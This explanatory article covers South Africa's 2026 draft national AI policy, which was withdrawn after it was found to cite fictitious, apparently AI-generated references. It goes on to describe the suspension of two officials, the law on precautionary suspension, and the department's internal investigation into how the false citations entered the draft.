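# The suspension and investigation of South African officials over AI-generated references in the draft national AI policy

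## The draft AI policy and its false references

On 10 April 2026 the South African government published a draft national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) for public comment. Sixteen days later the responsible minister withdrew it because its reference list cited academic articles that do not exist. On 30 April the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), which wrote the draft, announced that it had suspended two officials. The mistake was awkward for a document about the responsible use of AI, since chatbots and similar tools are well known for inventing sources.

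A national policy in South Africa states what the government intends to do. It is not a law, though legislation, regulations and budgets may follow from it. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) aims to set national priorities and norms for AI, while leaving sectors such as manufacturing, energy and transport to work out their own plans under common principles. The draft builds on an August 2024 policy framework and 32 submissions about that framework, and describes itself as a "work-in-progress".

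The most concrete proposals were for new institutions. The technology news site TechCentral counted seven, including a National AI Commission and an AI Insurance Superfund, which would compensate people harmed by AI. The drafters also proposed tax breaks, grants and subsidies to attract private companies, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). In the draft, the department also called for training public servants to use AI and for holding public-sector systems to "a higher standard of explainability and accountability".

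Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March. The official notice groups this decision with a special sitting on 1 April. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, announced the approval on 2 April, as the law firm Bowmans noted in *South Africa* (2026). The communications minister signed the notice on 9 April, and it appeared the next day in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. The public had until 10 June to respond.

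### Who answers to whom

The minister who signed was Solly Malatsi, a member of Parliament for the Democratic Alliance (DA) and the political head of the department. The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, is the senior civil servant who runs the department; staff answer to her, and she answers to Malatsi. Omega Shelembe signed the foreword on 9 April as acting director-general, and Jordan-Dyani's signature is not on the draft.

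Malatsi in turn answers to Parliament, which oversees the department through its portfolio committee on communications and digital technologies. The committee can call the minister and his officials to explain themselves. It invited the department to a briefing on 26 May, which Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced the day before. The committee cannot discipline civil servants, a power that lies within the executive.

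Khusela Diko, who chairs the committee, belongs to the African National Congress (ANC). The ANC and the DA have governed together since 2024, but they remain rivals, and some of what Diko and Malatsi's DA colleagues said about the affair was party politics. When Diko demanded that Malatsi withdraw the draft, another DA minister, Dean Macpherson, called the demand "the very definition of grandstanding", TechCentral reported.

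### How the references came to light

One warning about the references reached the minister's office from Article One, a public benefit organisation that promotes public participation in government. In the week of 20 April, its executive director, Tyronne McCrindle, asked Malatsi for a longer comment period, arguing among other things that the policy was complex and that the department had supplied too little background on the effects of AI. McCrindle described what happened next in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, an opinion article for the news site GroundUp. Someone told him that the reference list contained a fictitious academic journal, and he checked the list and found six sources that seemed fabricated. The minister's office replied to his first letter that it could not commit to an extension, so he wrote again, this time about the sources.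 He told the minister that the department's failure to check them was "already an indication of negligence".

McCrindle did not say who had tipped him off, and his article does not list the six. The public learned the details from News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). News24's journalists went through the reference list, asked journal editors about articles they could not find, and questioned the department before publishing.

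Accounts differ on whether that story came out on 24 or 25 April. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) links to it at a web address dated Friday 24 April. But TechCentral wrote on the Sunday that News24 had revealed the citations "at the weekend", and Malatsi first responded publicly on the Saturday. A date in a web address often records when an editor created the page, which can be hours before it is published. Saturday 25 April is therefore the more likely publication date, and the page was probably created the day before. McCrindle dated both his letters to earlier that week. If he remembered correctly, the minister's office had a written warning about the references before the story appeared.

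### What was wrong with the list

Entry 5, for example, cites "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa", a 2023 article supposedly by O. Babatunde and P. Mnguni in the *AI Policy Journal*, volume 2, issue 3, pages 143 to 156. News24 could find no evidence that the journal exists, and no article of that title in any major journal.

Entry 9 is harder to identify as false because the journal it cites is real. It lists "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability", attributed to A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh, as a 2022 article on pages 207 to 217 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, volume 41, issue 2. The journal's managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, told News24 that it had published no such article and that nobody with the surname Burman had ever written for it.

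News24 printed three more false entries, all attributed to real journals. Louise Simpson, managing editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, said the article had not appeared in any issue. Karamjit Gill, editor-in-chief of *AI & Society*, said only that he "can't locate" the one credited to his journal, and News24 could not find it on Google Scholar. For the *Journal of African Law* entry, the journalists relied on their own search of the issue. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three citations by hand and concluded that they did not exist. He then asked an AI tool, which gave the same answer, but that adds little when the problem is false references generated by AI.

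News24 wrote that "at least six" references were made up and that it could not establish the exact number, so the true figure may be higher. By June, ITWeb was writing of "as many as six", which presents the minimum as a maximum.

Six of the 67 references, or about 9 per cent, were fictitious. But 28 of the 67 record submissions on the 2024 framework from bodies such as Microsoft, Huawei and the state electricity company Eskom, which leaves 39 works that a reader might try to look up. The five fictitious references that News24 printed are all among those 39. If the sixth is too, about 15 per cent of those works were fictitious.

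Checking the references need not have taken long. None of the five printed entries has a web link or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article, whereas most of the other journal articles in the list have a DOI. Many real articles lack one too, so its absence doesn't prove that a reference is false, but a checker could have started with these entries. Entry 27 suggests that nobody read the list closely. It combines a Human Rights Watch publication and an article from the website IT-Online into a single reference, an ordinary clerical error that could have happened without an AI tool.

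### How a language model invents a citation

False but plausible output from a generative AI model is usually called a "hallucination". A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its training text contains a vast number of references, so it has learned their form: surnames, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers. When a user asks for a source on AI law in South Africa, the model can fill in each part with something probable, even if no such article exists. Checking whether the article exists is a separate step that requires a search tool or a person. Anné Verhoef, a philosophy professor who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that such tools anticipate which citations would make a text seem "credible, authoritative and scientific".

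The false entries fit this description closely. They combine real journals and plausible volume numbers with articles that nobody can find, as one would expect from a model writing without a search. Rachel Adams, in *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa’s AI Policy Moment*, also thought generative AI was the likely source, though she defended the policy's provisions as substantive and the process behind them as lengthy and consultative. Still, one cannot tell from a reference's form which tool produced it or who used that tool.

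### The withdrawal

The department at first played the matter down. It told News24 that it was reviewing the list, including how "minor referencing discrepancies" might have arisen, and that the draft had gone through many versions since 2024. It said these "technical referencing matters" did not affect the substance or integrity of the policy. News24 had also asked whether anyone had used an AI tool to write the draft or its citations, but the reply, as News24 reported it, did not answer that question.

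On Saturday 25 April Malatsi wrote on X that he had asked the director-general to investigate and to act against anyone responsible for wrongdoing. Diko, also on X, told him to withdraw the draft immediately and to stop looking for "a scapegoat (or should we say a scape-bot?)", according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*.

He withdrew it the next evening. His statement, which the law firm Fasken reproduced in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, contradicted the department's first reply almost word for word. He wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". He said internal questions had confirmed that the list contained fictitious sources. "The most plausible explanation", he wrote, was that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification",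 but he did not say who had included them or what tool had generated them. So by 26 April the government had confirmed that the references were false, but the use of AI was still an inference, though a strong one.

Malatsi also promised "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance", according to the government news agency SAnews in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Consequence management is the South African government's phrase for holding officials to account for failures.

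The post on X did not cancel the notice in the Government Gazette, and the formal steps took another seven weeks. Cabinet, which had approved the draft for publication, also approved its withdrawal. Ntshavheni announced the decision on 5 June and said it would allow the policy to be reworked, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). She said the draft was published in March, perhaps because its title page reads "March 2026", but the gazette is dated 10 April.

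Malatsi then withdrew the original notice "in its entirety" through a gazette dated 12 June, ITWeb reported. The comment period had nominally run in full and closed two days earlier. The department then planned to send a revised draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. The redraft has since been delayed and is now due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment to follow, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

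## The suspension and the officials named in the press

On Thursday 30 April 2026, four days after Malatsi withdrew the draft, Jordan-Dyani announced that the DCDT had placed two officials on precautionary suspension with immediate effect. She blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools" but did not say who had used them. She said the department had begun an internal review to determine the facts and would make the outcome known. *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (Moyo, 2026) quotes her statement at the greatest length.

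Jordan-Dyani did not give the officials' names, ranks or job titles. The Department of Home Affairs did give ranks that day when it announced, in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use linked revised white paper*, that it was suspending a chief director and a director over false references in an immigration policy. A rank alone may not identify anyone, but it determines which disciplinary code applies.

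Outlets disagree about the date of the DCDT's statement. Moyo, writing on Friday 1 May, said Jordan-Dyani had issued it "yesterday", while TechCentral wrote that she issued it "over the weekend", which would mean 2 or 3 May. The correct date is almost certainly 30 April, because BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*, dated that day, quotes from the statement.

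Jordan-Dyani had the authority to decide on the suspension. Heads of department are responsible for staff discipline, according to the Department of Public Service and Administration's *Clarification on reported suspension costs across national and provincial departments*. Malatsi could press for action, as he had on X. In a letter to Diko on 28 April, he asked to appear before the portfolio committee after the investigation finished. He would not say whether anyone would be fired because he did not want to influence the outcome, according to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026).

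### A precaution, not a penalty

The DCDT imposed precautionary suspension, which removes someone from duty while the employer investigates an allegation. The Labour Appeal Court of South Africa called this a "holding operation" in *MEC for Education, North West Provincial Government v Gradwell* (2012). Under South African labour law, an employer may also suspend someone as a punishment for misconduct, as a milder alternative to dismissal.

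An official on precautionary suspension stays away from work but remains employed on full pay, whereas dismissal ends the employment contract. A member of the Public Service Commission argued in SAnews' *PSC concern about delays in handling suspensions* that the employer therefore does not breach the contract by suspending an official.

The state can also use a precautionary transfer, which moves the official to another workplace or to other duties during the investigation. The official is still paid but keeps working. The Department of Public Service and Administration, which sets the rules on discipline for national and provincial departments, wants managers to prefer transfers to suspensions to save money.

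The disciplinary code that applies to an official depends on rank. Officials from director upwards belong to the Senior Management Service (SMS) and are disciplined under chapter 7 of the SMS Handbook. The minister for public service and administration sets its terms without collective bargaining. For lower ranks, the main code is Resolution 1 of 2003, an agreement signed in the Public Service Coordinating Bargaining Council, where the state negotiates with public-sector unions.

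Paragraph 2.7(2) of chapter 7, which the Labour Appeal Court quoted in full, allows a precautionary suspension or transfer only if an official is alleged to have committed a serious offence and the employer believes that the official's presence at work might jeopardise an investigation, or endanger people or state property. The official stays on full pay, and the measure "does not constitute a judgment".

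Official announcements often repeat that last point. When President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended the director-general of the Public Service Commission under chapter 7, The Presidency's *President places Director-General of PSC on precautionary suspension* (2020) included almost the same wording. Jordan-Dyani made the point less formally at the portfolio committee's briefing on 26 May 2026, where, according to ITWeb, she said that precautionary suspension "does not give the presumption of guilt". Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references* has a longer version of the remark, which adds that the department suspended the two officials so that it could investigate without their involvement.

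That reason fits the handbook's second condition, but it could also support a transfer, since moving an official to unrelated work also ends their involvement in the investigation. Suspension is safer if the department fears that someone might delete files or influence colleagues, but Jordan-Dyani did not say she feared either.

A suspension does not presume guilt, but the courts have required grounds for suspicion. In the *Gradwell* case, the education minister of North West province suspended Errol Gradwell, the acting head of the province's education department, in July 2010 over alleged financial misconduct. The Labour Court declared the suspension unlawful without considering whether the allegations had any basis. The appeal judges held that this was a mistake. They wrote that a suspension is justifiable only if there is a prima facie reason to believe that the employee committed serious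 misconduct, meaning evidence strong enough on its face to call for an answer. They found such evidence against Gradwell and upheld the suspension.

By that standard, the DCDT needed some evidence against each of the two officials before suspending them, but it did not have to test that evidence or hear a defence first.

### Whether the department had to hear them first

The courts have changed their position on whether employees have a right to be heard before a precautionary suspension. In *Gradwell*, the Labour Appeal Court found that they did, based on the Labour Relations Act's ban on unfair labour practices. A chance to object in writing would normally be enough, because the employee keeps full pay, the suspension should be short, and a lengthy inquiry beforehand could defeat its purpose. Gradwell had about 18 hours to respond after an extension, which the court considered sufficient.

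In *Long v South African Breweries*, the Constitutional Court removed even this requirement. Long was a district manager whose duties included keeping the company's vehicles legal. In May 2013 one of its trailers, unlicensed and in disrepair, was involved in a fatal accident. The company suspended him on full pay while it investigated, then dismissed him in October. An arbitrator awarded him two months' pay for the suspension, partly because the company had not heard his side first and partly because the suspension had lasted unreasonably long.

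The Labour Court set that award aside. In a unanimous judgment on 19 February 2019, the Constitutional Court agreed that an employer need not invite representations before a precautionary suspension, according to the Constitutional Court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2019). The judges reasoned that such a suspension is not disciplinary, so the rules on fair disciplinary action do not apply. Whether it is fair depends on whether the employer had a fair reason and whether the suspension harmed the employee. The judges accepted the need to investigate as a fair reason and said full pay would generally soften any harm.

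The judges cited *Gradwell* in support, which is odd, since *Gradwell* had recognised the right they were rejecting. Still, *Long* is the later decision and comes from the higher court, the Constitutional Court. South African Breweries is a private company, but the Labour Relations Act also covers civil servants, as Gradwell's own case shows.

An employer can still bind itself to do more. In *Bombela Operating Company (Pty) Ltd v Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration* (2025), a case in the Labour Court of South Africa, a train driver argued that his employer's disciplinary code entitled him to respond before it suspended him. The judge accepted that an employer may act unfairly if it ignores such a promise in its code or in a collective agreement. But the driver had never tried to use the right, and he lost the compensation an arbitrator had awarded him.

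Paragraph 2.7(2) does not entitle a senior official to respond before being suspended. Unless another public service rule does, an official would be unlikely to overturn a suspension merely because the department had not asked for a response first.

### The 60-day limit

If the employer suspends a senior official as a precaution, chapter 7 requires it to hold a disciplinary hearing within 60 days. The chair of the hearing then decides on any further postponement. The period can be shorter for lower ranks. An October 2025 award from the ELRC, the bargaining council for public education, restates a collective agreement's rule that the employer must hold the hearing "within a month or 60 days", depending on the matter's complexity and the length of the investigation.

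If 1 May counts as the first day, the 60th day was Monday 29 June 2026. TechCentral gives a later date for the announcement, which would move the deadline to 1 or 2 July. If the one-month period applied to either official, it ended around 30 May.

Departments have read the handbook's time limit for holding a hearing as a deadline for starting one, as in *Department of Public Works v Vukela and Others*. On 28 July 2020 the public works minister, Patricia de Lille, suspended her department's director-general in a letter stating that the hearing would "commence" within 60 days. The department scheduled it for 17 and 18 September, beginning 51 days after the letter. The suspension was to last until the hearing was over, however long that took.

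At the 26 May briefing, Jordan-Dyani gave a shorter timeline, saying the department intended to conclude the whole process within 60 days, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The briefing fell on the 26th day of the suspensions, so just under five weeks remained.

Under a Directive on Discipline Management, in force since 1 April 2024, a suspension lapses automatically if no hearing takes place within 60 days, and the official is expected back at work. The then public service minister, Mzamo Buthelezi, explained this in Business Day's *Money spent on paid suspensions a source of concern, says minister*. The chair can extend the suspension but must justify this in writing. Buthelezi did not say that the allegations would also lapse, so a return to work would not mean that the department had cleared the official.

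Failing to comply with the directive is itself misconduct. But Buthelezi conceded that his ministry could not directly punish a head of department who ignored it, and could only refer the case to someone with that authority.

### How long suspensions last and what they cost

At the end of December 2025, national and provincial departments had 674 officials on precautionary suspension or transfer, out of about 1.3 million employees. Of those cases, 516, or 77 per cent, had exceeded the 90 days that the government allows for completing disciplinary proceedings.

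These figures, from the Department of Public Service and Administration, combine people at home on full pay with people transferred to work elsewhere. The department says that most of those in the delayed cases were on transfer. It also describes the other 158 cases as "completed" within 90 days, but includes them in its count of officials still suspended or transferred. It may have meant only that those cases had not yet passed 90 days.

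Very long cases are less common. Nine of the 516 had lasted more than a year, and the department lists five that had lasted more than two. It also found one that had lasted more than six years, though that official was working in another section. In September 2024, Buthelezi reported 54 suspensions of more than a year among 471 officials. The later count includes transfers and the earlier one may not, but the drop is large enough to suggest that departments have been clearing their oldest cases.

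Departments attributed the delays to difficulty finding people to present or chair cases, postponed hearings, appeals, the complexity of cases, and staff who lacked capacity or skills. The Public Service Commission has also blamed reliance on outside lawyers. Senior officials' cases can also be delayed. In October and November 2024, the public service department tried to clear 66 overdue suspensions of senior managers and resolved 36.

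The cost of suspending officials on full pay is disputed. On 4 May 2026, days after the DCDT's announcement, a parliamentary committee responded to press reports that these suspensions cost the state about R800 million a year. Its chair, Jan de Villiers, said they pointed to "serious weaknesses in discipline management", according to the Parliament of South Africa. The Department of Public Service and Administration rejected the R800 million figure and gave R204 million instead.

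A confusing label may explain the difference. The department's table for 2025/26 lists R72.2 million for national departments and R132 million for provinces, both marked "per quarter", but gives their sum as the total for the year. Multiplying that sum by four, as the label implies, gives R817 million, which is close to the figure in the press.

Earlier figures support the lower total. Buthelezi told Parliament that national departments had spent R50.9 million on suspensions in the whole of 2023/24. The department's table shows R51.8 million for the same year, again marked "per quarter". These amounts are so close that the table's figures must be running totals rather than quarterly amounts. If so, the R204 million covers April to December 2025, and spending at the same rate would reach about R272 million over a full year. The department also dates the R204 million to the end of March 2025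 in one place, which contradicts its table.

This shows that a formal 60-day limit is weak evidence that a case will end within 60 days, especially when it involves senior staff and a dispute over who did what. It does not predict how long the DCDT's two suspensions would last.

### The two names

On the first weekend of May, the Afrikaans Sunday newspaper *Rapport* cited unnamed senior government sources as saying that the investigation focused on Dumisani Sondlo, the department's head of AI policy, and Mlindi Mashologu, its deputy director-general for digital society and economy. The two men reportedly had until Wednesday 29 April to explain how made-up sources got into the reference list. MyBroadband relayed the report in English on 3 May.

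Both men had often posted on social media about their part in developing the policy, according to *Rapport*. Before the suspensions, Schutters wrote in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* that Sondlo was the department's AI policy lead and had presented and championed the draft. At a government technology conference in 2025, Sondlo told Daily Maverick that developing the policy was "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough". The men's public role in the policy explains why an investigator would want to question them, but it does not show who added the false references, since the person who leads a policy does not necessarily compile its bibliography.

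*Rapport*'s anonymous sources support only the claim that the men were under investigation. Senior people in government could well have known this, and a specific deadline is a detail they might have had. But readers cannot tell who the sources were, how directly they knew about the investigation, or whether they had a political reason to direct attention towards civil servants. MyBroadband repeated *Rapport*'s account, so its article does not independently confirm the claim.

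It is even less certain whether Sondlo and Mashologu are the two suspended officials. MyBroadband said this was "unclear". It had asked both men and the department for comment but received no immediate reply.

It is reasonable to infer that the suspended officials are the people named in *Rapport*, but neither MyBroadband's reporting nor the department's statement confirms it. *Rapport* named two people with a deadline of 29 April, and the department suspended two the next day. The web address of *Rapport*'s article contains the Afrikaans for "two seasoned officials suspended", so the newspaper may have made the connection itself. But a web address is usually a shortened headline, and this one could combine the department's announcement with the sources' account of the investigation. The matching numbers could also be a coincidence. An investigation can begin with the people in charge of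 a document and then turn to others who worked on it, and Malatsi had promised consequences for quality assurance as well as drafting.

If the men asked to explain the references are the suspended officials, the deadline is of some legal interest, because the department would have sought their explanation before suspending them. *Long* did not require it to do so. Even then, asking them to explain some references is not necessarily the same as letting them argue against suspension, which was the opportunity at issue in *Gradwell*.

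*Rapport*'s sources, as MyBroadband relayed them, described the focus of an investigation and reported no findings of guilt. Confirmation that the department had suspended either man would not establish his guilt, because a precautionary suspension comes before any finding.

In the week of the suspensions, the ANC's Shaik Subrathie demanded that Malatsi name the officials responsible for drafting and quality assurance. On 26 May the department still had not named the two suspended officials. Jordan-Dyani told the committee that public service rules and labour law governed the process, and that the department was limiting what it disclosed to keep the process fair.

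*Comms department gets full complement of DDGs* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that an official DCDT document announcing three senior appointments in June listed Mashologu among the department's six permanent deputy directors-general, in the post that *Rapport* had given. He therefore still held that post on 9 June. The listing does not show whether he had been suspended, because an official on precautionary suspension keeps his post.

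## The internal investigation and the disciplinary process

On 25 April 2026, the day he first responded publicly to News24's story, Malatsi asked the director-general, Jordan-Dyani, to investigate. Three days later, he told Diko, the chair of the portfolio committee, by letter that he had ordered a full investigation into the circumstances behind the "unacceptable occurrence", according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*. He promised consequence management for officials who had failed in their duties. He also wrote that it would be in the public interest for the department to give Parliament "a transparent explanation of the outcomes", and asked to meet the committee once the investigation and a corrective plan were complete.

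On the same day, the ANC's study group on communications, made up of the party's MPs in that field, called on Malatsi to appear as soon as possible. It wanted "a full, transparent account of the internal review process", including any consequence management he had started or planned. The department said Malatsi's letter had gone to Diko before the ANC published its demand.

Under Malatsi's timetable, MPs would have received complete findings on a date that depended on the department, whereas an earlier briefing would give them partial findings sooner. Parliament listed consequence management among the subjects of the 26 May briefing. The investigation was still under way that day, so MPs heard only partial results, and Jordan-Dyani declined to confirm the most important one.

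### From internal questions to a formal inquiry

The department began with informal inquiries. Malatsi told the committee that after News24's report "we immediately internally got in touch with" the director-general and the officials who had worked on the policy, to find out whether the allegation was true (TechAfrica News, *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal*, 2026). By the evening of 26 April they had confirmed that the references were false, though News24 had already done most of the checking by writing to the journals. Jordan-Dyani's internal review examined the harder question of how the references had got into the list.

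A month later, the department seemed to have found no more fabricated references than News24 had. Malatsi told MPs that "at least up to a maximum of six references" came from AI hallucinations, although News24 had given six only as a minimum. Neither Malatsi nor Jordan-Dyani reported that anyone had checked the rest of the list. According to The Citizen, a new advisory panel was to authenticate all the references.

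Investigators also had reason to ask when the first warning arrived. Malatsi said the department "had not picked up" the problem before the news reports, according to TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink*. But Article One may have warned him before then, in a letter that MyBroadband dated to 24 April, according to Moonstone. The letter went to the minister, not the drafters, so his statement about the department may be literally true. Nobody has said publicly who opened the letter or when.

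### ChatGPT and the editing

Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the investigation was in its final stages by 26 May. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*, wrote that two officials were on suspension "so far", which left open the possibility of more suspensions.

The director-general gave two provisional findings. One, according to Moonstone, was that the two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in editing the document. ITWeb attributed the information to internal discussions with "the officials", a term that could include people the department had not suspended.

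Before the acknowledgement, the use of AI had only been inferred. Now people involved in the draft had admitted it, although the public knows of their admission only through Jordan-Dyani. She did not say in either version who had used ChatGPT, and an official could have been acknowledging its use by a colleague or a whole team. She also did not say whose account it was or what the user had asked for, and "editing" could mean anything from correcting grammar to rewriting chapters.

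Correcting grammar would not explain the false references. A chatbot asked to improve the English in a paragraph returns the same paragraph, perhaps with a detail changed or lost. If ChatGPT had garbled a genuine reference this way, a reader could probably still find the article under a slightly different title or year, but News24 reported no such near match for any of its five examples. These references look as if a chatbot invented them, as it may well do when a user asks it to add sources.

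Malatsi's remarks at the same briefing suggest this too. According to TechAfrica News, he spoke of non-disclosure around the use of AI in formulating the policy, "and most importantly in the references". Reuters (2026) took him to mean AI use in compiling the references. The minister therefore linked AI to the reference list, whereas the director-general linked it to the editing. The officials faced disciplinary hearings, so they had an interest in choosing the milder word. They may also have given a fuller answer that Jordan-Dyani shortened.

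### The document from Chile

Jordan-Dyani also reported that officials had received a document from Chile, translated it from Spanish into English and used it as background for the draft. She called it "the source at which the information emanates in terms of those references", according to Moonstone. Diko asked whether the fictitious references had come from the Chilean document. Jordan-Dyani did not confirm this and said that it was still under investigation.

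She sounds more certain in ITWeb's report, which quotes her as saying the department had managed to "locate and pinpoint" where the references came from. ITWeb, The Citizen, TechAfrica News and TechCabal did not mention Chile in their reports of the briefing. The explanation therefore depends on Moonstone's account, though Moonstone quotes her directly and there is no particular reason to doubt the quotation.

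Moonstone does not give the document's title, author, date or sender. None of the coverage consulted, which runs to September 2026, identifies it. Nothing connects Jordan-Dyani's remark to Chile's national AI policy, in place since 2021, though that policy would be an obvious one for South African drafters to read.

The draft gives her explanation little support. None of the 67 references that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies listed is a Chilean publication. If the drafters relied on a Chilean text enough to take references from it, one would expect them to cite it as well. But people do leave background reading out of their reference lists, so the absence of a Chilean text is only weak evidence against her explanation.

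The subjects of the false references are a bigger problem. Four of the five that News24 printed have "South Africa" in the title, and the fifth is about Africa. A Chilean author writing in Spanish would have little reason to cite several English-language articles on AI law and ethics in South Africa. A study comparing countries might cite them, but it would probably also cite some work on Latin America, and the list has none.

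### Clues in the reference list

The reference list can also help date the false entries. The department's framework of August 2024, *South Africa National AI Plan* (2024), has 12 references. All 12 reappear in the 2026 draft, and none of them is among the five false entries News24 identified. Someone therefore added the false entries in the 20 months between the framework and the gazette. The 28 submissions on the framework account for many of the other additions, which leaves 27 new works.

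Of these 27 entries, 16 have titles without quotation marks. They are mostly general works on AI and machine learning, and 12 of them also appear in the draft's footnotes. The other 11 have titles in quotation marks, and all concern South Africa or Africa. None of these 11 appears in the 24 footnotes in the first half of the draft, and they include all five false references that News24 printed.

A change of citation style often means that entries came from different places, so the simplest explanation is that these 11 came from the same source. Three of them include commentary from 2024 with South Africa's AI policy framework in its title, so this material cannot be older than the framework. A Chilean document is unlikely to have such a bibliography. A more plausible source would be a paper on South African AI policy or a chatbot's answer to a question about it.

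Some of the 11 may be genuine. Entries 19 and 22, on accountability in African AI policies and on AI ethics in South Africa, are journal articles in the same style as the false ones. They may well exist, and News24 did not include them among its five examples, but it would be sensible to check them when looking for the sixth false reference.

No one compiled the reference list directly from the footnotes either. Footnote 23 cites a 2008 article by Sohail Inayatullah on the "futures triangle", a planning method, but the only article of his in the list is from 2023 and was carried over from the framework. Because the list and the footnotes were kept separately, a drafter could add works to the list that supported nothing in the text, and a reader following the footnotes would not find them.

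This evidence is all circumstantial. An editor might have put quotation marks around some titles for unrelated reasons, and no one can tell from punctuation who added an entry.

### How the references could have got in

An investigator could check in minutes whether the false references were already in the Chilean document by searching the bibliography of the Spanish original for Babatunde and Mnguni, Burman and Sewpersadh, and the rest.

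The false references could also have appeared during translation. In the reported remarks, Jordan-Dyani did not say how the officials translated the document. An ordinary translation would not change the country in a title, but if the officials also asked a chatbot to adapt the text to South Africa, it might have turned works about Chile into works about South Africa that nobody had written. This is speculation, but it would explain how references with a Chilean origin came to have South African titles. The department could test it by checking whether the Spanish bibliography contains recognisable counterparts, such as an article on regulating AI with "perspectives from Chile", and whether the false versions were in the English translation before anyone used it in the draft.

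The references may have entered the draft during editing, if someone asked ChatGPT to add sources or expand a thinly referenced passage. They would then be missing from both the Spanish text and its translation, and would first appear in a version saved after the editing. The draft went through many versions, so the department should have a series of files to compare. The minister's office may have some too, as Malatsi said his side was "very, very robust in the feedback to the department from the very first draft", according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. The requests to ChatGPT may also survive, because it normally saves conversations until the user deletes them. If an official used a personal account, however, the department might need that person's cooperation to see them.

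Alternatively, an official could have copied the 11 entries from an outside document, such as a consultant's memo or a submission on the 2024 framework, whose author had used AI. Searching the submissions for the false titles would be easy.

The public evidence suggests that the false references most likely came from someone asking a chatbot for South African sources, either while editing the draft or separately. The least likely explanation is that a Chilean bibliography already contained them. The department has much better evidence than any outsider, and Jordan-Dyani may have seen documents that explain the connection. But she was not ready to confirm it when the investigation was supposedly almost over.

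How the references got into the draft could affect the penalty. An official who copied them in good faith from a document someone else supplied would have made a different mistake from one who asked a chatbot for sources and pasted in the result, although both would have failed to check them.

### Hearings within weeks

Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the department had appointed an investigating officer and disciplinary chairpersons and expected hearings to begin within weeks. In such a process, the investigator collects documents and statements, and the department decides whether they justify a misconduct charge. A chairperson then hears both sides and decides whether the official is guilty and, if so, the penalty. The plural "chairpersons" suggests a separate hearing for each official. Appointing them before the investigation had ended also indicated that the department expected to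 bring charges, although Jordan-Dyani did not report any.

According to Moonstone, she said "We do not want to make it a punitive process" and rejected the suggestion that the department was looking for scapegoats. Officials also told MPs that consequence management was non-negotiable, The Citizen reported. These assurances are hard to reconcile because, although accountability can include training and better procedures, a disciplinary hearing can end in a penalty, including dismissal.

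It is unclear when the 60 days for completing the process began. Jordan-Dyani said the period was in line with public service requirements, which suggests she was counting from the suspensions. In that case, the department had until about 29 June to finish the investigation, bring charges, hold the hearings and reach decisions. If she was counting from the briefing, it had until 25 July. The later deadline would have been more realistic, since the hearings had not yet begun, but the rule for senior officials does not work that way.

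A court can also interrupt a hearing. In July 2026 a Labour Court judge, K Allen-Yaman, halted disciplinary proceedings against three employees of the Matjhabeng Local Municipality after finding prima facie evidence that the chairperson may have relied on legal authorities invented by AI (Moyo, 2026, *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*). The hearing cannot resume until the court has reviewed two of the chairperson's rulings. Nothing suggests that the DCDT's chairpersons relied on invented authorities, but if one did, an official accused of failing to check AI output would have an obvious objection.

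### Home Affairs and its outside lawyers

The Department of Home Affairs had a similar problem in the same week, with false references in its revised policy white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. On 30 April it suspended a chief director in the responsible unit and said that on 4 May it would suspend a director involved in the drafting. It also appointed two independent law firms to manage the disciplinary process and review its policy documents, according to BusinessTech. The review was to go back to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

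The DCDT kept its investigation under the director-general. Press accounts of the briefing do not establish whether the investigating officer and the chairpersons came from inside the department, so some of them may have come from outside. The department also brought in a seven-member expert panel under Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand. Mzekandaba's list of the panel's duties includes assessing the withdrawn draft and recommending real sources to replace the fictitious ones, but not investigating the officials.

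An internal inquiry can start without a contract, and its investigators know who worked on which version of a document. Within about a day, the DCDT confirmed that the references were false, and it suspended the two officials within a week. But Home Affairs, which hired law firms, suspended its chief director on the same day as the DCDT's suspensions, so hiring them did not slow it down at that stage. The law firms may still cause delays later, since the Public Service Commission has blamed reliance on outside lawyers for some of the delays in disciplinary cases.

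The DCDT's approach was weaker on independence. Jordan-Dyani oversaw the investigation, announced the suspensions and reported the findings, while running the department whose checks had failed. She had not signed the draft, which counts in her favour. But an investigator who answers to the head of a department would find it hard to ask why its senior managers missed the references, and harder still to question the minister's office. An outside firm could question them more freely, although the department would still pay it and write its instructions.

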